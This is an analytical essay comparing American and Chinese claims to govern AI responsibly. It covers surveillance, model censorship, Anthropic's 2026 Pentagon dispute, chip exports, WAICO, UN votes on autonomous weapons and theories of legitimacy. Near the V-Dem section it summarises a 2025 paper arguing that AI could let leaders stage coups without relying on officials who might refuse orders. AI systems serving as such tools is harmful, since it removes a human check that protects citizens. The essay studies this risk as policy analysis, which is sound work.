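The most serious documented case of data-driven surveillance is in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine records from checkpoints, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app for the platform and found that it marked people as suspicious for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to an official bulletin leaked to journalists that year, the platform picked out 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent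 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training" centers.

Xinjiang's government wrote the centers into its regulations in 2018, though Chinese diplomats called the leaked documents fabrications. Beijing says the centers were vocational schools to counter extremism, and that they closed after the last students graduated in 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing and the UN office disagree about how coercive the centers were, but both accept that they existed. Officials sent people there without a trial, and no Chinese court has heard a challenge to the system that selected them.

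Outside Xinjiang, remedies for surveillance in China depend on who conducts it. Law professor Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that made visitors scan their faces, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to pay him and delete his data. China's 2021 privacy law also covers government bodies, but if one of them breaks it, the prescribed remedy is for a higher body to order a correction.

China sometimes holds its officials to account. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned 1,317 people's pandemic health codes red, which stopped them from traveling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. After an outcry online, the city's Party disciplinary body named and punished five officials. This kind of accountability can be quick, but it works only when senior officials want it. Nobody could have used it against the policy in Xinjiang, which came from the country's top leaders.

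American police have misused the same technology. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters because software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and barred its police from arresting anyone based solely on a face-recognition match. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, after a resident, Ed Bridges, complained that it had scanned him twice.

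Federal immigration enforcement is a harder case for the American claim. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces in the street. According to an internal document it later obtained, people could not refuse a scan and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had told the committee that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate.

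A person detained after a false match can ask a judge to order their release, and Nord and colleagues count thousands of lawsuits over due process in the deportation campaign. Getting compensation or changing the policy is much harder. The Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible to sue individual federal border agents for damages. The main federal privacy law protects only citizens and permanent residents. In 2025, the administration dismissed most of the staff of the department's civil rights office.

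A person wronged by the police in Detroit has a remedy that nobody has in Kashgar, a city in southern Xinjiang. A foreigner wronged by a federal agent in Detroit has a much weaker one. The asymmetry is therefore large for citizens dealing with local police and smaller for immigrants dealing with federal agencies. But the claim that American police use AI under law does not by itself distinguish the United States from China, since Beijing can also point to statutes.

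### What models may say about politics

Both governments try to influence the politics of AI models. Under China's 2023 measures, AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate anything that incites people to subvert state power. Companies must run refusal tests before launch, partly to enforce these rules.

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, in Chinese and in English. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. The country a model came from made more difference than the language of the question, which suggests that developers had trained the Chinese models to avoid these subjects, and that learning from censored Chinese text was not the main cause. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times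 as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. Pan and Xu's result is better evidence, because the White House had asked CAISI to look for such narratives.

Publishing the weights weakens this control abroad. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer the forbidden questions. A Brazilian newspaper could use that version, but a company in Shanghai couldn't legally offer it to the public.

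The nearest American equivalent is Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it makes a company that breaks these terms liable for the cost of removing its model.

Each government treats its own politics as neutral and uses its power over companies to steer models towards those politics. Trump's order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a distorting ideology and names nothing comparable on the right. A Democratic president could write the same order with conservative ideas as the example, and Republicans would call it censorship. Pressure has also gone beyond procurement. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump low on fighting antisemitism.

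Trump's order and China's rules differ in scope and penalties. Trump's order covers only what the government buys, so a company may sell any model it likes to everyone else, and the most it can lose is a government contract. Budget officials later let companies comply largely by disclosing how they had instructed their models. A Chinese company that ignores the rules can't launch at all. Nothing in the American order protects the president from criticism. Anyone can check this by asking an American chatbot for the worst failures of Trump's presidency and a Chinese one for the worst failures of Xi's.

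The claim that American AI leaves people freer to discuss their own government is therefore asymmetric and can be checked. The asymmetry would shrink if companies found it cheaper to build one version for both the government and the public, because everybody would then use a version that reflects the government's preferences.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A government that needs private companies' AI can misuse it only if the companies cooperate. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026 is the best test so far of whether an American company can refuse to cooperate.

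Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarizing the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth declared on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

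Hegseth had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the move "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

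Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Part of the government's argument would be just as strong if the countries were swapped. Any defense ministry might avoid software that its maker could change during an operation, and nobody has a right to a military contract. But the designation also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which goes further than declining to buy it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

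So Anthropic could refuse publicly, keep its terms and sue a cabinet secretary, and in court one judge ruled for it and another dissented in its favor. But it lost the Pentagon's business, and in June the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models for a time. The next company will probably weigh those consequences before refusing. The refusal also did not prevent the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could go to its competitors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days.

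No Chinese AI company has publicly refused the Chinese military and sued, as far as outsiders know. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies do sometimes resist quietly. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly declined in 2019 to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. Open defiance is riskier. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they blocked his company Ant from going public in what would have been the largest stock market debut in history, and Ant didn't sue.

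The claim that American companies can refuse their government is still asymmetric, and outsiders can check it in court records, but it is weaker than in January 2026. If the full appeals court lets the September ruling stand, American officials will find it harder to use the claim against China, because a government that can blacklist a company for its terms of service has much of Beijing's power.

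### How the difference could disappear

If the American score on V-Dem's index kept falling as fast as it did in 2025, it would reach China's in about three years. That is very unlikely, because the experts' ratings of elections would also have to collapse, and V-Dem's investigators warn against extrapolating current trends. A smaller decline could still matter a great deal, because the value of democratic checks depends on how quickly they stop an abuse.

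In the invented country A, institutions had a 50 percent chance each year of ending misuse, and the country spent 17 percent of its time under it. If that chance fell to 20 percent, the share would rise to 33 percent, and at 5 percent it would reach 67 percent. Country A would still do better than country B, which spent 83 percent of its time under misuse, but the difference would no longer be reassuring.

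Secret programs may already be near the lower figures. From 2001 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists the proof in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled the program unlawful and Congress ended it, nearly fourteen years after it began. If such programs typically lasted fourteen years, they would have about a 7 percent chance of ending in any year, and country A would be under secret misuse nearly 60 percent of the time. One case can't establish a rate, but this one shows how much depends on somebody finding out.

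Congress is one body that could investigate how the US government uses AI, but V-Dem's experts think it investigates the executive much less than it used to. Their rating of whether it does so in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. The administration has also dismissed inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, at 17 or more agencies.

AI could remove another way that government abuses come to light. Edward Snowden was able to leak NSA secrets because the agency needed thousands of people to run its systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that leaders have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that AI could end this dependence. Their argument applies equally to China, where the reluctance of ordinary officials is one of the few checks on the government.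 If both governments automated their security agencies, the United States would keep its advantage in accountability only where judges and legislators could inspect the AI and order an end to its use.

The gap could also narrow if China allowed citizens to sue the police over surveillance or let newspapers report on it. Neither index shows any movement in that direction, and Freedom House's score for China is unchanged from a year ago.

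## How each power treats other countries

Courts and elections mostly protect the people who live under them. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, foreign customers lost them too, and people abroad could not vote against the government responsible. A government can be accountable at home and still be a poor steward of AI for Kenya or Brazil. Claims to serve allies, the developing world or humanity therefore need separate evidence about what each power lets other countries have, which common rules it accepts and what its companies sell to foreign police.

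### Who gets American AI

American chip controls have restricted poor countries less than Chinese officials suggest. Under rules from October 2023, exporters needed a license to send the most advanced chips to China, Russia and more than forty other countries, including several in the Gulf. A Kenyan company could generally buy them, and the price was a bigger obstacle than the controls.

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It would have given eighteen close partners almost free access, given almost none to a group that included China and Russia, and limited how many chips all other countries could buy, including the NATO allies Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying.

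Since then, access has depended more on deals. In 2025 the administration let NVIDIA resume selling its H20 chip to China, although its Action Plan had called for tighter controls, as Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* points out. Chinese officials responded that the chip might contain tracking and remote shutdown features, and they discouraged companies from buying it. American officials have made similar accusations about Huawei's network equipment. Neither government has published proof, so the two accusations look alike to an outsider.

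Politics can also decide who gets chips. A headline on the page of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Washington relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. The Emirates had already signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a nonbinding American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. The Week's *How Pax Silica would help India take advantage of Gulf AI infrastructure* (2026) lists the other signatories that January as Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and Qatar. All eight countries are rich, but India, which is poorer, joined in February.

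For everyone else, the main American offer is an export program that Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose a complete package for a country or region, from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. If officials approve it, they help with diplomacy and federal finance. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist writing in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, thinks the Action Plan behind this program was generally meant to create dependence on American products, and notes that it described partners largely as possible customers or obstacles.

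Kratsios has promised buyers the opposite of dependence. One way to check such a promise is to ask what would still work if the buyer fell out with the supplier:

| What a country gets | Who can have it | After a falling-out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced American chips | Most countries that can pay; China and some others only under license | Installed chips keep working, but replacements can stop |
| Closed American models | Customers in countries that the company and Washington allow | Access can end the same day |
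| American export packages | Countries for which officials approve a proposal | Buildings and chips stay, but closed models may not |
| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone with enough computing power | Downloaded copies keep working, but new versions can stop |
| Complete Chinese systems, such as those Huawei sells | Governments that buy them, often with Chinese finance | Hardware stays, but maintenance and updates can stop |

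A country that runs its own open-weight model has the same control over it whether the model is American or Chinese, and one that rents a closed model has little control either way. The table therefore doesn't support American officials' claim that countries that build on American AI keep control of it while those that build on Chinese AI become dependent. The June withdrawal showed that Washington can cut off foreign users even by accident, since nobody has suggested that it was trying to punish them. Kratsios's promise might still be true of particular packages. Buyers could settle that by publishing their contracts, which would show who holds the model's weights and what happens if Washington revokes an export license.

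### What China shares, and may stop sharing

The two powers differ on open-weight models, and the difference is easy to check. Chinese officials can point to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as a free download that ranked third on one index at its launch in July and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open-source models above 10 billion. That number exaggerates how many people use them, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but nobody seriously disputes that the models are popular. The difference is one of degree, since American companies publish weights too, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3.5.

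China's sharing of AI models may not last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download their model weights. If Beijing stopped foreign downloads, its claim to share AI as a public good would lose most of its support. Sharing could also end for commercial reasons. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argues that a company can't charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run, and that Chinese developers may lack the money to continue.

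The claim that China helps poorer countries build their own capacity can't be settled yet, because Xi's pledges run until 2031. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, suspects that much of the new cooperation consists of projects that China was already running with individual governments.

Xi's complaint that other countries stretch national security in AI does worst on the symmetry test, because China does it too. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value. It would review sales for use in advanced chips, or in AI with potential military uses, case by case. American officials had long claimed similar power over foreign-made goods that relied on American technology. Beijing suspended the rule the next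 month as part of a truce with Washington. Chinese officials can fairly say that Washington began the practice and has gone further.

### What WAICO is, and who stayed out

China's most ambitious offer to other countries is WAICO. On July 16, 2026, 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include 13 African countries, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia in Europe. By November, Xinhua reports, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, and China's legislature had been the first to ratify the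 agreement.

SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members have nearly half of the world's people. The share is about 40 percent by ordinary population figures, and more than two fifths of those people are Chinese. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, which hold competitive elections, as well as Russia, Iran and Myanmar, which don't hold free ones, so WAICO is not a club of dictatorships.

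R. P. S. Bhadauria, a retired general writing for the Indian military think tank CLAWS, notes that no major Western economy signed. The United States, the UK, Germany, France, Japan and Australia all stayed out. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Ghana aren't on SESEC's list either. China can say that any state may join WAICO, a verifiable difference from the G7, but it can't yet say that the developing world has chosen WAICO to speak for it.

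Under the founding agreement, a Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can also admit states and international bodies as observers. The organization is to concentrate on building capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. In August the members were still settling its leadership, and Blablová found little information about how it would work or who would pay. If China supplies most of the money and staff, equal votes on the Council may give other members little influence. Hosting also gives a government influence, as the United States showed in 2025 when it refused visas to the Palestinian president and his officials before the UN's annual meeting in New York.

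Bhadauria cites the journalist Elizabeth Gibney's judgment in Nature that WAICO is unlikely to govern the AI industry in any enforceable way, which lowers the stakes for both sides. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, tells CEIAS that China could make state control of information seem normal by training officials and setting standards. Officials who attend the courses could confirm or refute this by publishing what the courses teach.

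### Votes and signatures on AI governance

The two powers were closer at the UN as recently as 2024. In March the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China co-sponsored it. In July China sponsored a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with American support. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

After the American government changed, Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The claim that the United States rejects global governance of AI while China accepts it is therefore asymmetric and easy to check. But it applies to the Trump administration,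 and a successor could make it false within months.

Missing signatures need more careful reading. About sixty countries, China among them, signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, and the United States and the UK refused. Vance's speech there had already made the American objection clear. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. So one government refused because it disliked the whole direction, and the other said it wanted something more substantial. (British officials may also have wanted to please Washington, which would look the same from outside.)

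Countries also divided less neatly in the most recent vote than Chinese officials suggest. On November 25, 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so 43 percent of the states that took part voted in favor. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the EU as well as the United States. The EU had supported the UN's scientific panel, so its objection to one text is weak evidence that it opposes a role for the UN.

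### Whether universal forums serve their backers

China gives up little by supporting the UN and gains several advantages. Every member of the General Assembly has one vote, and China has spent decades building support among the countries that hold most of the votes. Blablová expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Trisha Ray, in the Atlantic Council's collection, argues that the United States once gained similarly, because its power to set the agenda let it keep subjects out of discussion as well as raise them. In the 2000s China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa objected to American control of ICANN, the body that manages internet addresses. On this reading, each power prefers the forum where it expects to do well, and a Chinese official who defends the UN and an American who defends Pax Silica have similar motives.

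A self-interested offer can still benefit those who accept it. A Ghanaian minister gets to take part in the discussions whatever Beijing's reasons for including Ghana. The motive matters mainly because it helps predict when the support will stop. The best evidence of motive would be how a sponsor responds to a ruling against it, and outside AI both powers have poor records of accepting such rulings. The United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against it over Nicaragua. China calls a 2016 arbitration award against its claims in the South China Sea null and void. No international body has yet ruled against either country on AI.

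Chinese officials are also starting to suggest discussing AI rules directly with the United States. In September, a journalist asked whether the new bilateral dialogue with Washington marked a shift towards the American approach, and the foreign ministry's spokesman replied that the UN should still be the main channel (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). Guterres had told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026), and bilateral talks involve even fewer countries than the G7. Wang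 may have meant only that the two should prepare proposals for the UN. The test is whether they take any draft there before agreeing on it.

### Military AI

Every government in this comparison says that humans must control weapons that use AI, but their votes and signatures are more informative than that statement. The table covers the main UN votes and the summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The summit texts are not legally binding.

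| Step | US | China | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit text, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | For | Abstained | For | For | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | For | For | For |
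| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | For | For | For | For |
| UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, December 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

In December 2024 the United States appeared more willing than China to accept common principles, but a year later China appeared more willing. The 2025 autonomous weapons resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with the United States voting against it alongside countries including Russia, North Korea and Israel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China has been more consistent, but it has repeatedly abstained on autonomous weapons.

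China also defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In 2018 it proposed defining them by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its abilities on its own. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not be banned, so Chinese officials can support prohibition without giving up much.

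European governments were less united than the table suggests. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Most of them are near Russia, which voted against, and fear being bound by limits that Russia would ignore. The Dutch defense minister called this a prisoner's dilemma at A Coruña, where only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the text.

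Governments became more reluctant as legal duties came closer. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a campaign group's summary, reports that 163 states supported the latest resolution in committee in October 2026, up from 156 the year before. In November the parties to the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons met in Geneva. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) recounts that Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the result, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a digest of a Guardian report, adds that the United States, the UK,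 France and Germany also resisted being bound. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can hold back more than a hundred. The UK and the main EU states have a better record than either leading power on voluntary principles, but that advantage shrank when the talks turned to binding law.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The UK, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Their votes against the 2025 nuclear resolution don't contradict that commitment, because the resolution covered the whole system of command and communications, not only the decision to fire. Nobody outside these governments can check whether any of them keeps the promise, so it is a mirror claim until somebody finds a way to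 inspect it. That will be hard, because these are the most secret systems that states own.

### Selling surveillance

American officials often accuse China of exporting its police state, and Chinese companies do sell a lot of surveillance equipment. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Britain's Institute of Development Studies estimated in 2026 that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built systems that watch streets and recognize faces.

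In 2023 the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied 1,636 deals for face-recognition technology made between 2008 and 2021. China led with 201 export deals, and the United States had 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, and the researchers found no such pattern for American exports. This is the best evidence for the American accusation, but it can't show whether Chinese companies sought out governments in trouble or those governments chose them because their cameras were cheapest.

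Western suppliers look much worse when the comparison includes spyware, which secretly takes over a phone. Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023, 56 of them from companies based in Israel or connected to it. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had sold Chinese police much of the technology behind the police surveillance system, including equipment used in Xinjiang.

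Pakistan's surveillance and censorship systems have used technology from both China and democracies. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that the country's national firewall first ran on equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and later on technology from Geedge Networks, a Chinese one, with American and French components. A German company's products supported a separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages.

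Western and Chinese law differ in one respect. Washington blacklisted the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua in 2019 over Xinjiang, and the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021. EU exporters need a license for surveillance tools that could be used for repression. China has no comparable public practice of refusing exports on human rights grounds, and its principle of respecting sovereignty protects the buying government, not the people under surveillance. The claim that Western governments restrict the surveillance trade more is therefore asymmetric and checkable, but it is false that the West doesn't supply repression. Published lists of approved and refused licenses from all the exporting countries would show how much the restrictions achieve.

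### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Each power says that other peoples would rather have it in charge. Pew Research Center asked them, more or less, in the spring of 2025. Its interviewers in 25 countries asked adults how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively, with four possible answers from "a lot" to "not at all". Pew reported the median, meaning the middle country's figure when all are in order:

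| Regulator | Trust a lot or some | Trust little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead is asymmetric and checkable, and so is the American lead over China. But nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably raised its figure. Pew didn't poll in China, and only four of the countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) have joined WAICO, so the survey provides little evidence about the governments that China courts most. Trump's tariffs were also in the news during the fieldwork. Few respondents can have known much about these regulators' AI rules, so many were probably reporting how they felt about Brussels, Washington and Beijing in general.

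Trust of this kind is evidence of legitimacy only in the sociological sense. A government that foreigners trust will find it easier to get them to share incident reports or adopt its tests. Distrust would also be a reason to doubt any power that claimed to speak for people who mostly distrusted it, which is a problem for both Washington and Beijing. But people can trust a bad regulator or distrust a good one. Pew also asked about trust in each power to regulate AI effectively, so a Kenyan who answered "a lot" for the EU hadn't agreed that Brussels should decide what happens in Kenya.

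## Does being the better steward give a right to lead?

Even if a country's stewardship claim passes the symmetry test completely, and its rival's officials admit in private that advanced AI would be safer in that country's hands, the country still hasn't shown that it has a right to lead. Similarly, a neighbor who is better with money than your brother isn't entitled to run your bank account.

Officials rarely spell out how they get from one to the other. The argument they need goes roughly like this:

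1. State A is a better steward of AI than state B.
2. One of the two will lead, and no better arrangement is available.
3. A will still be the better steward in later years, under later governments.
4. Other countries ought to accept the lead of the best available steward.
5. So A is entitled to lead.

Swapping the names can help to establish only that A is the better steward. How much the other premises have to prove depends on what "lead" means, and officials use the word for at least three things:

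| What the state wants | What this does to other countries | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| To have the best models | Leaves them behind, and may expose them to accidents | That it isn't endangering them to get there |
| To hold a rival back | Costs the rival, and often bystanders too | That the danger is real and the limits fit it |
| To set the rules for everyone | Binds people who had no vote | That those people have reason to accept its decisions |

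A country doesn't need permission to build a good model, so whether it is a better steward than its rival hardly matters when it builds one. Being the better steward matters more when the country defends export controls. A right to set rules for everyone is much harder to establish, and the White House asked for something close to it when it said it wanted American standards to govern AI worldwide.

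### What makes a rule-maker legitimate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) developed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. On their account, legitimacy in the normative sense requires that officials be morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. The people subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on liking each rule. For example, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason to follow even the ones they dislike.

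Their standard has several parts:

- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should go on consenting to the institution. Buchanan and Keohane presume that this is necessary, but deny that it is enough.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim weakens if some feasible alternative would provide much more.
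- **Integrity.** Its conduct must not differ grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.
- **Openness to challenge.** It must publish the information and reasons that outsiders need to judge it, and let them dispute whom it answers to and for what.

This standard was designed for institutions that states create together, so a government could object that it wasn't meant for a single country. But a government that sets AI rules for other countries is doing the same kind of job with less consent, so it would be odd to hold it to a lower standard.

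A country that is better than its rival meets only part of the test of comparative benefit, because the rival is only one of the alternatives. The other criteria apply to each candidate separately, so both can fail. The mass detentions in Xinjiang make it very hard for China's government to meet the criterion of moral acceptability. That is a strong objection to Chinese rule-making, but it doesn't show that Americans should make the rules instead.

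Both governments do badly on openness. The White House hasn't published its framework for evaluating frontier models, and Chinese regulators don't publish the results of their security assessments. Buchanan and Keohane compare such cases to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Careful states also keep secrets, but a state that wants others to follow its rules owes them reasons, even if it has nothing to hide.

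The consent criterion is awkward for Chinese officials, who often point to how many governments support them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government with no legitimacy of its own can't pass any on by signing a treaty. On their view, the signatures of Brazil and Kenya on WAICO's founding agreement count for much more than Myanmar's. They also doubt that a weak democracy consents freely when staying out would badly hurt it. That doubt applies equally to a small country that accepts American terms because it needs American chips.

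They also warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Officials make a similar mistake when they argue that their country must lead because no other can, since being able to do something important doesn't give anyone the authority to do it alone.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authority must serve the people under it. Roughly, it is legitimate over you on some matter if you would follow the reasons that already apply to you better by obeying it than by using your own judgment, and if getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself. A pharmacist can have this kind of authority over how many pills you take, but nobody has it over whom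 you marry.

On this view, the comparison between the United States and China hardly matters. Ghana needs to know whether it would do better by following American instructions than by using its own judgment, including any advice it can get from elsewhere. The answer will vary by subject. If the best testers in the world warn that criminals can use a certain model to break into banks, Ghana's banking regulator should probably follow their advice. But Ghanaians have good reason to decide for themselves whether their judges should use AI in sentencing.

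Raz's theory gives a technical leader some authority, but only on narrow subjects and over countries that lack the expertise. Its main weakness is that it gives this authority to whoever is competent. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's central thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. A Ghanaian might similarly complain that nobody in Ghana had any say in the decisions of an excellent foreign regulator. Raz could reply that people should decide such matters for themselves, but then much of the disagreement would be about which matters those are.

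### Whether voters at home protect foreigners

Courts, elections and a free press make the American government easier to correct than the Chinese one, but mostly for Americans. Buchanan and Keohane treat this as a general defect of democracies. A democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, and it tends to disregard the legitimate interests of everyone else. More accountability can even make things worse for outsiders. Their example is the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to the biggest donor countries. A president who reserved scarce AI capacity for American hospitals while Kenyan ones went without might well gain votes.

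After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Congress protected Americans' phone records but still let the National Security Agency collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed the law allowing this in 2018 and 2024.

Europeans got some protection because of pressure from the EU's highest court, not from American voters. The court struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and the rulings threatened the business of American companies. In 2022 Biden created a special review court to hear complaints from people in countries his government designated, all of them European. Kenyans had the same complaint, but their market was too small to put similar pressure on the American government.

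American democracy does help foreigners in one way. Reporters and campaigners can find out what the government does abroad and publish it, so a Kenyan is more likely to hear about an American abuse than a Chinese one. But the Kenyan usually can't stop the abuse. A democracy becomes answerable to foreigners only when it gives them some power over it, such as a right to sue in its courts or a treaty that it can't easily leave.

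### Preferring one's own country

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by saying only that it wants its country to lead because it is responsible for its own people. It could leave open whether this would be best for the world.

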